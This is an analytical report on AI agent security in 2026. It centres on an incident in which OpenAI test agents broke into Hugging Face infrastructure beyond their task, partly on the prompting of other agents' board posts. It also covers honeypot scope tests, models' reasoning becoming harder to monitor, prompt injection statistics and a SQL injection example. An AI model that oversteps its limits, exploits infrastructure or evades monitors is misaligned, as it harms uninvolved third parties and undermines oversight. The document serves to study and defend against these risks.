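OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the break-in involved "dangerous actions that no human directed". Agents running an unreleased research model carried out most of it, and some running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but they continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

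Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to independently analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. The account of how the behaviour developed during training therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

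No outsider had planted an instruction, so even a perfect filter for hostile emails and web pages would have had nothing to block when the agents first broke the rules. Something like injection then helped the behaviour spread. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted a go-ahead on a shared board, with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. Treating messages from other agents as untrusted might have kept some agents out of the attack, but it would not have stopped the ones that started it.

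Limits on access had a better chance of stopping the agents, and OpenAI had some in place. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared service that could reach the internet and was used to install software packages. OpenAI has since added barriers meant to keep one compromised service from giving access to everything else. This applies least privilege to the agent's surroundings as well as its tools.

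The incident also shows that the guarantees some system designs offer depend on nobody being able to tamper with the software that enforces the rules. Assuming this is reasonable when the threat is a sentence in an email that a mail assistant reads, but less safe when the agent itself is good at finding software flaws and has a reason to look for them.

An ordinary office assistant is unlikely to do this. The benchmark told the models to attack software, and OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could make them over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around a test. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both findings after the incident, and by then it had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

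The cause was ordinary. The agents kept trying when they should have given up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Everyday tasks can also have no permitted solution, such as getting a refund from a shop that won't give one or a ticket for a sold-out concert.

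### Testing whether an agent stays in scope

OpenAI turned the incident into a test by surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks with honeypots, pieces of security infrastructure placed as bait that a model might attack instead of solving the task. When it launched its next flagship model, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

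Shortly before the launch, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported a rate of 56% for Sol. That is the share of tests in which Sol tried to access the bait, in a simulation of the benchmark where it was told to develop exploits. OpenAI reports the 48% under the same honeypot test's name and doesn't explain why the figures differ. Neither figure estimates how often Sol exceeds its authority in normal use, because OpenAI picked tasks that invite cheating and ran them without its production safeguards.

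Astra's score of zero is a large improvement on either figure. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and it had been training newer models to avoid that kind of behaviour. As with Opus 5's zero in the browser tests, a model that fails rarely could also score zero by luck.

Other tests support the improvement but not the figure of zero. In an OpenAI test using computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. Adding a reviewer that checks the agent's actions cut the rate to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol, so it helped Sol much more. In another test, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer after it had blocked an action, even when OpenAI had deliberately made the reviewer easy to evade.

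The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra still took out-of-scope actions in simulation. OpenAI's 0% result covers one family of tasks with one kind of bait, so the two findings are compatible, and the 0% doesn't describe the model's behavior in general.

Astra may also be harder to supervise when it oversteps. OpenAI relies on reading the model's written reasoning to catch the next incident early. When it asked Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that this reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, although Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

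## Why are agents deployed before the problems are solved?

OpenAI released Astra even though it had found in its own tests that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Microsoft sells Copilot while calling indirect prompt injection an inherent risk. These companies know about the weaknesses but deploy agents anyway, in large part for money and because a seller often loses little when its agent harms somebody.

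### Revenue and rivals

Companies already earn a lot from agents. In December 2025, Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year within six months of its public release. The same month, Salesforce told investors that recurring revenue from Agentforce, its agents for sales and customer service, had passed $500 million a year, more than four times the figure a year earlier.

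These statements document the revenue, but they don't show that either company left out a protection to earn it. That link is an inference from the fact that protection can make an agent less useful. Strict rules can stop an agent from finishing much of its work, as Progent's did on AgentDyn. A customer would notice that on the first day, but might use an unprotected agent for years without receiving a hostile email.

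Default settings are more direct evidence of what sellers put first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that analysts at Gartner, a technology advisory firm, concluded that AI browsers' defaults "prioritize user experience over security". *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), by one of those analysts, adds that many of these browsers keep data about their users by default. The sandboxes in Claude Code and OpenClaw are also off by default. Buyers share some of the blame. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has observed that early adopters in a hurry to automate tend to put features and quick results before safety.

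A company that holds an agent back may also lose users to one that doesn't. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to say so publicly if it did. The clause covers severe harms rather than privacy leaks, but the same competitive pressure applies to ordinary products, where the safety rules are looser.

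Buyers also worry about rivals. In a survey for the third quarter of 2026, Gartner (2026) found that "AI-driven competitive displacement" and miscalculating one's AI strategy had both entered the top five emerging risks for businesses, so firms seem to fear choosing badly as well as falling behind. The survey does not show how many firms bought an agent because they worried about rivals.

Governments face similar pressure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, works on security standards for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists security, wide adoption and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the programme's aims.

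### Security that buyers can't see

A company choosing between two mail assistants can find out in an afternoon which one writes better replies, but it can't easily tell which one would obey a well-written hostile email. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer one.

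Published test results help buyers only a little, because a seller can choose which ones to quote. A model looks much safer, for instance, when an attacker gets one attempt instead of a hundred. In Cisco's tests of eight models with public weights, attacks spread over several messages succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. Defences built for a single message gave less assurance in long sessions. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, wants buyers to treat resistance to attacks over many messages as a separate measure.

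Even a careful inspection can't catch malicious code that is added in a later version, as happened with the postmark-mcp package. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. This is sensible, but a small firm without security staff may not be able to judge a supplier's explanation.

Nobody has measured how much Akerlof's problem (buyers can't judge quality before they buy) weakens the security of agents, and it may be easing. Anthropic publishes prompt injection test results that compare its models with its rivals', so at least one seller seems to expect security to win customers.

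### Losses that fall on someone else

If an attacker had used EchoLeak, Microsoft's customers would have lost their files, while Microsoft would have had to fix the flaw and repair its reputation. Contracts can further limit how much of a customer's loss the seller has to cover. OpenAI's US consumer terms in 2025 capped what it would owe a user at the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid over the previous twelve months. A large business can negotiate better terms than someone with a monthly subscription, who has to accept the standard ones.

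Other victims never agreed to any terms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had no part in, and people in a family group chat have no contract with the company whose agent reads it.

It can also be hard to prove what caused a loss. Many users give an agent their own password or access key, so the records show only that the user's account took an action. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that shared credentials can make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. Someone whose agent sent money to the wrong account would struggle to show whether the model, a hostile web page or the original request was at fault.

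Any claim about how much this changes companies' decisions is again an inference. But economists have long argued that people take more risks when others bear the losses, and there is no obvious reason sellers of agents would be an exception.

### The case for deploying now

Keeping agents off the market also means that people lose the work agents would have done. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says of AI browsers that "the productivity gains are real". He adds that a firm must ask whether its security can handle an agent with so much access. This is only his opinion, but he has little professional reason to play down the risks. Programmers have adopted coding agents in large numbers despite their faults, which is better evidence that the benefits are real, at least where somebody checks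 the work.

Supporters can also argue that real use reveals attacks that laboratory tests miss. Outside researchers found EchoLeak in a finished product that Microsoft had already protected in several ways. A live service also produces records of attacks. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an injection, so the defender could notice a run of failed tool calls before an injection succeeds. NIST received more than 600 responses to a February 2026 paper on agent identity and plans to study real deployments for its next guidance.

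But researchers can learn many of the same lessons without exposing everybody. Aim Labs needed access to Copilot to find EchoLeak, but it didn't need millions of employees to connect their mailboxes. A company learns from attacks on its users only if it keeps useful logs and someone reads them. The need to learn from real use is a stronger argument for a limited release to people who know they are taking part in a trial than for switching an agent on for everyone.

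The best argument for early deployment is that developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do. In the webinar that IAPP covered, Snap lawyer Justin Webb points out that anyone can send a calendar invitation that could compromise an agent that reads it. He suggests that organisations separate agents that handle only internal material from those exposed to the internet, and give the exposed ones more filters and monitoring. David C cites a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. Like Biba integrity, this rule is safe but leaves a mail assistant unable to do much for its user.

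NIST describes a compromise in which the user approves a "flight plan" of permitted actions, and software stops the agent if it goes outside them. Some agents work well within such limits. For example, a firm whose agent only pays known suppliers has little to gain by waiting for researchers to solve prompt injection in general. The case for deploying a personal assistant before then is much weaker, because it is useful only if it can access nearly everything.

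### SQL injection

The web itself spread while it was badly insecure, and few people now wish that it had waited. SQL injection is the closest parallel to prompt injection from that period. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up an account by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a query:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = 'Dana'
```

A hostile visitor can type `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name. The quotation marks end the name early, and the database receives a different query:

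```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the visitor gets every account. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the structure first, with a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = ?
```

The database interprets this command before it receives the visitor's text, so it can treat the text only as a name. It searches for someone called `x' OR 'a'='a`, finds no match and returns nothing, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise the attack.

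Security researchers described SQL injection in the late 1990s, and Java programmers had been able to use parameterised queries since 1997. Even so, David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, when many websites used SQL and few were protected against injection. He says a decade of breaches led to better defaults and that the flaw is now rare on websites. It still occurs in other software. In May 2023, criminals exploited it in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

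So for more than a decade, many developers left out a protection that was effective, easy to add and already available. This is a bad sign for agents, because their protections are harder to add and less effective. Developers also can't simply copy the old fix, since ordinary language has no grammar like SQL's, as Narisetty and colleagues point out.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Each vulnerable website needed its own fix, but a few companies run the most widely used agents and can update them for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot after EchoLeak.

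### Memory safety in Android

Android is a more hopeful example. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory meant for them, and attackers have exploited these memory-safety errors for decades. Languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically. Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in these languages. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

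Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Old code tends to become safer as people find and fix its bugs, and most new bugs appear in new code. Once most of the new code was in safer languages, the total fell.

The parallel for agents would be to leave existing products alone and build every new one around a strict harness. This could partly work, since the faults that Trail of Bits found in OpenClaw's permission checks were ordinary software bugs, which better tools and habits can prevent in new code.

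Google's switch from C++ to Rust is a poor comparison for the model in an agent. Google gave up little by switching, because Rust lets a programmer write almost any program that C++ does. But agent designs with security guarantees complete fewer tasks than those without, and some can't do open-ended work at all. Models also don't become safer with age as code does, because developers replace them every few months.

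### Card fraud

Nobody has ever solved card fraud. The *Nilson Report*, a trade publication, put worldwide losses at about $34 billion in 2023, between six and seven cents for every $100 spent. People use cards anyway because somebody else usually pays for the fraud. In 1970, the US Congress limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50.

That rule protected customers and gave the banks a reason to look for fraud, since they had to pay for much of it. The card networks later used liability to give US shops a financial reason to buy chip readers. From October 2015, a shop without one generally had to cover the loss when somebody paid with a counterfeit copy of a chip card.

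Card fraud, which is bounded in the sense used earlier, is the most useful of the three precedents. It shows that a technology can become mainstream with a permanent rate of crime if the total damage stays small and the losses fall on companies able to reduce them. An equivalent rule for agents might make the provider refund any payment that a planted instruction caused.

Refunds can repair financial losses, but not harms such as an employer learning about a worker's diagnosis. A fraudulent card payment is also easier to dispute, because it has an amount, a date and a recipient, and the cardholder can say she didn't make it. If a hijacked agent pays a false bill, the user had asked it to pay her bills and given it the access it used, so lawyers could argue for years about whether the payment was "unauthorised". Agents also have no equivalent of the card networks, whose contracts specify in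 advance which company pays.

### Companies that say no

Gartner has made the industry's clearest attempt to keep agents out of offices. In December 2025, it told security chiefs to "block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Its reasons included hijacking by planted text, stolen passwords and expensive mistaken purchases. It also worried that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training.

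Gartner repeated the advice in January 2026 in a Computer Weekly article, *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, and doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. It told firms to block these browsers for now and pilot them once they were more secure. It said firms that wanted to experiment sooner should limit trials to staff who understand AI and to low-risk tasks without sensitive data. Xu gives the example of ChatGPT Atlas. Within days of its release, researchers found a serious flaw that could have let an attacker into users' accounts.

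Nobody has published a good count of how many firms followed the advice. In July 2026, TechTarget's *Evaluating browser security in the AI search era* reported that companies were using several browsers for different levels of risk and putting stricter controls on AI features. This suggests that many firms are managing AI browsers rather than banning them. Managers also can't enforce a ban on tools they don't know about.

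Gartner's advice could even help some agents spread. It suggested that firms experiment with suppliers they already trust, and named Microsoft's Edge browser as an attractive choice if it gained more agent features. This would give a company that already keeps its files with Microsoft a reason to change supplier rather than wait.

Signal has asked for more restraint than Gartner has, but it has little power to enforce its requests. It can hide its own window from Recall, and it can try to persuade Microsoft, Google and Apple to make the other changes it wants.

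### Insurers

Insurers could slow deployment by refusing to pay for agents' mistakes. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many insurers use, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" caused by generative AI. The other two remove parts of that cover.

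These exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which mostly pays for accidents such as a customer's fall. A business whose agent leaks files or sends money to a criminal would be more likely to claim on a cyber policy or professional liability insurance. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more relevant to these risks, because it excludes claims involving almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors, fund managers and firms that make professional errors.

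Insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but it isn't known how many will use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects some version to spread quickly. She also thinks insurers have reason to hesitate, because nearly every business now uses AI and a policy that excludes it is hard to sell. Some insurers may charge more for the risk instead.

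Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, argues that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover a business at all. He works for ISO's parent company, which sells the forms, but the argument is reasonable. The law firm Fenwick compares AI with cyber risk. Older policies covered hacking without mentioning it, but insurers then excluded it and later sold separate policies for it. If AI follows the same path, insurers will have to work out which agents are riskier, and could offer lower premiums to firms that limit what their agents can do. That would help with the problem that buyers can't see how secure an agent is, but it would take years, because insurers need a record of claims before they can set sensible prices.

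### Who answers for an agent's acts?

Courts have only begun to decide who is responsible for what an agent does. Around August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops on its users' behalf. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court treated the user directing the agent as the one accessing Amazon's systems under the main US computer-crime law.

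The ruling probably makes agents easier to deploy, because it weakens one way for websites to keep them out. It also treats the agent's access as the user's own. The court considered only one statute, at an early stage of the case, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays when a planted instruction sends the agent somewhere its user never intended.

The European Commission had a similar idea when it proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Under Article 26, a consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract the agent proposes, only some of them, or none. A company that earned a commission for proposing a purchase would have to disclose the commission and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. This would remove one hidden conflict of interest. But a consumer who chose to confirm everything would soon face the approval fatigue that weakens other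 defences. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after its entry into force.

Another EU law, the Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024, puts more of the risk on sellers. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from defects even if it was not negligent. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal files, but not a purely financial loss such as a payment to the wrong account. The victim must also show that the product was defective, which may be difficult when every agent on the market has the same weakness.

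### The pauses of summer 2026

AI companies have shown they can stop when something goes badly wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation, network controls and monitoring around it. It resumed smaller work under stricter rules but kept its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at launch limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

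OpenAI also accepted some disruption for its customers, warning that Astra's monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent ran for a long time. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while for software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

The pause is evidence that competition does not always override caution. But it followed an unusual incident that had a named victim, drew public attention and was clearly traceable to OpenAI. The pause was meant to make training safer and prevent serious cyberattacks. Ordinary agents stayed on sale throughout, although their prompt injection and privacy problems were well known. Those problems cause small losses to scattered people, many of whom will never find out, so they put far less pressure on a company to stop.

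### Which rules bind agents in December 2026?

The EU has the most detailed binding rules, but few of them deal with hijacked agents, and the most relevant have yet to start.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
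| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding since 11 September 2026 | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Starts 11 December 2027 | Secure design, secure default settings and updates |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Let consumers decide when an agent needs confirmation |
| NIST's tenets for agent identity | Voluntary | Give each agent its own identity and minimal, temporary access |
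| US practices for agent incidents | Voluntary | Contain, monitor and report agents that exceed their task |

The EU AI Act bases its requirements on how an AI system is used. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that most AI falls into the lowest tier, minimal risk. An ordinary mail assistant probably belongs there or in the tier above, which mainly requires telling people that AI is being used. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, and its developer would eventually have to protect it against manipulated inputs.

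Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. But a high-risk system already on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. This gives firms another reason to deploy early, because a company that launches a recruitment agent before the date could avoid duties that a later competitor has to meet.

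The EU can act faster when it wants to. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate technical safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a provider would struggle to defend itself by pointing only to its terms of use. The EU has no comparable rule for assistants that foreseeably follow instructions in strangers' emails, although the GDPR does require companies that process personal data to keep it reasonably secure.

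The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, so it probably applies to an agent that runs on the user's own computer, but many purely online services fall outside it. From December 2027, manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If regulators decide that a general weakness to planted instructions counts as such a vulnerability, probably nobody could sell a general-purpose agent under the Act. Regulators seem more likely to treat the weakness as a risk that manufacturers must reduce, and manufacturers will then need to know how much reduction is enough.

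US federal work on agent security is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed, announced its agent programme in February 2026. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out NIST's ten principles for agent identity. Under these principles, according to Biometric Update, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. Those records would make it much easier to decide who should pay for a loss. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which fits the evidence on filters.

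The other federal document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), responds to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It advises mainly organisations that train or test very capable agents to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points, and to start or resume work only when their leaders find the risks acceptable. But it covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, which excludes what an agent does because of a prompt injection, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. The hijacking of a mail assistant is therefore still an ordinary cybersecurity incident. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is still planning to update its general guidance on such incidents for AI.

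Although the guidance is voluntary, the law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agents could influence what large customers demand from suppliers and what regulators expect of banks and similar firms. But NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet all ten of its principles, and it hasn't yet published the practical guide to applying them. A bank that wrote the principles into its contracts today might be asking for features that no supplier can deliver.

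## What would count as progress?

A bank that wants to buy a secure agent must first decide how secure it needs to be. Willison (2025) sets the strictest standard. He rejects the common argument that a defence against prompt injection is worth having if it works 99% of the time, because no security fix is perfect. His counterexample is SQL injection, which parameterised queries stop every time if programmers use them correctly. If a programmer misses a query, fixing it makes the protection complete again. He argues that if these defences were only 99% effective, nothing people do online with relational databases would be safe.

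Others, including David C, treat prompt injection as a risk to manage, much as banks treat card fraud. Google says it continually looks for new kinds of attack on Workspace, its office software, and improves its defences. On this view, a low failure rate is acceptable if someone can estimate the losses and pay for them.

The right standard depends on the action. The risk-based standard suits actions that can do only limited harm and that somebody can reverse or refund, such as filing an email in the wrong folder or buying a $30 item that the shop will take back. It doesn't suit emailing a medical record to a stranger, deleting the only copy of a file or handing over a password, because a refund can't undo the harm. It suits some payments but not others. A firm can estimate its losses from mistaken payments to known suppliers under a cap, but not from unlimited payments to new accounts.

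A mail assistant may take both kinds of action in one session, so Willison's standard makes more sense for individual actions than for whole agents. For example, if someone finds a way around a harness's rule against sending attachments outside the company, the developer can fix the flaw, just as the programmer fixes a missed query.

### Reading an attack success rate

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, whatever happened before, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

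1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's test. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported figures were 33.6% and 63.0%, so the attempts weren't independent.

These numbers fit well with a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, ten attempts break 34% of the targets, and a hundred break 63%. Other mixtures would also fit three numbers, so the fit doesn't establish that Opus 4.5 behaves this way. But it shows why a particular user may not be safe even if the curve flattens. Someone whose task is in the weaker group faces more risk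 than average, and an attacker who keeps failing against one target can move to another.

VentureBeat gives a second example, from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level after about eight. The 78.6% is probably less precise than it looks. It equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, one more broken scenario would have added seven points.

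A result of zero successful attacks should be read with the same care. Anthropic's red-teamers broke none of 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 had Auto Mode on. If the true share of breakable scenarios is p, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹²⁹. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so the result rules out higher values of p at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios quickly approximates this bound.

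Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would give a much better bound of 0.23%, but the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent, because they share the same task and weaknesses. To show that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is breakable, a tester would need about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successful attacks. Even then, the bound would apply only to similar scenarios and attackers.

### From a rate to a number of victims

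Suppose a service has a million users, and each user's agent reads one hostile page every 100 days. Both numbers are hypothetical, but together they mean that the service's agents read 10,000 hostile pages a day. The expected number of compromises is that number multiplied by the attack success rate:

| Success rate per hostile page | Expected compromises a day | One user's risk over a year |
|---|---|---|
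| 3.7% (Opus 5 in the browser test, no safeguards) | 370 | About 13% |
| 0.08% (Opus 4.8 in the same test, with Auto Mode) | 8 | About 0.3% |
| 0.001% (hypothetical) | 0.1 | About 0.004% |

A single user might reasonably accept the risk in the second row, but the company would have nearly 3,000 compromised users a year. This is partly why people disagree about whether the same percentage is good enough. The 0.08% is uncertain because it comes from one success in 1,290 attempts, so the true rate could be about five times as high.

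The calculation probably overstates the danger from today's web in one respect, because the test used professional attacks and most of the injections Google found were amateurish. But compromises could also be clustered, which an average doesn't show. As Anthropic points out, one planted instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 10,000 agents read the same page, nearly all could resist it on most days and nearly all could fail on one day, so a company that insures against eight compromises a day should also plan for thousands at once.

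The attack success rate in a test can be higher or lower than in real life, depending on what the test attacker knows. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker doesn't know the user's conversation, so the planted text has to extract private information from many different conversations. This resembles an attack on everyone who visits a page. Anthropic lets its test attackers optimise against the exact scenarios in the test, and calls this assumption deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and that they risk detection with each attempt.

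That is fair for a stranger's web page but less so for an attack on one company, because the attacker can buy the same assistant and practise on it in private.

### Figures that mislead

The most familiar problem with benchmarks is that they use a fixed list of attacks. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warns that many benchmarks specify both the bad behaviour and the attacks in advance, which gives a false sense of security. Zou's team at Gray Swan ran a month-long competition in which people found about 60,000 policy violations and broke all 50 agents the team deployed. He also says recent models have made "incredible progress" and that he is generally hopeful.

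A model's score on a security test depends on which models the attacks were developed against. In the later Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way around, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. A strong new model could therefore score very well against attacks developed on its weaker predecessors. CAISI concludes that security tests have to keep adapting as attackers do.

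Saturated benchmarks, on which nearly every model does well, are another problem. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still used ART, the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic has retired, and allowed one attempt per attack. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Meta's model, compared with 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.8% for GPT-5.5 and 1.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such low rates can make models look safer than they are. In Anthropic's tests on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time.

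When testers replace a saturated test, nobody can compare the new model with last year's unless the testers run at least one model on both versions. OpenAI did this in September, when it revised some of its alignment evaluations and published results for GPT-6 Astra on both the old and new versions.

Tests run by vendors can also disagree about which model is safest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results for its three GPT-5.6 models, and Anthropic tested the same models on the Gray Swan benchmark:

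| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest of the three in the first column and the least safe in the second, so a buyer who saw only the first column could easily choose the wrong model. OpenAI's tests used attacks from GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, while the Gray Swan attacks came from people in a public competition. Neither column measures the true risk, and TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a breach in a real product.

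Finally, a product's attack success rate depends on its safeguards as well as its model, so it can't be treated as the model's own rate. In November 2025, according to Anthropic, attacks on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the browser succeeded 13.8% of the time with no safeguards, 10.8% with the existing ones and 1.9% with improved ones. The published rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards also fell, from 0.5% in its own card in May 2026 to 0.08% in the Opus 5 card in July, while the rate without them stayed at 31.5%. The most likely reason is that the safeguards changed.

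This matters to companies that build their own agents on a vendor's model. VentureBeat warns that the 0.5% figure applied to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, and that developers who connect to the model directly don't get those safeguards. It advises buyers to have the vendor confirm in writing which figure applies to them.

### What the four largest vendors disclose

VentureBeat compared the companies' disclosures twice in 2026. In February, only Anthropic published attack success rates for different settings and numbers of attempts. By late spring, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single robustness score of 0.963, for known attacks through connectors (links to outside services). Google's documents for Gemini 3 claimed greater resistance but gave no rate, and VentureBeat found only a test of Meta's separate guardrail software. OpenAI and Meta have since published more:

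| Company and model | Injection tests with published results | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark, and separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing | 1 to 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark, 10 or 200 per scenario elsewhere | None on Gray Swan's benchmark, on and off elsewhere |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-Red's attacks and Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark | On for Gray Swan's benchmark |
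| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | AgentDojo and Gray Swan's older ART benchmark | 1 in the summary results | Off |
| Google, Gemini 3 (spring 2026) | No rates | Not applicable | Not applicable |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) improves on the single score reported for GPT-5.5. It drops the connectors test as saturated and reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about eighteen. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra. In the card, OpenAI says that its jailbreak tests included attackers kept out of training, and does not say this about the injection tests.

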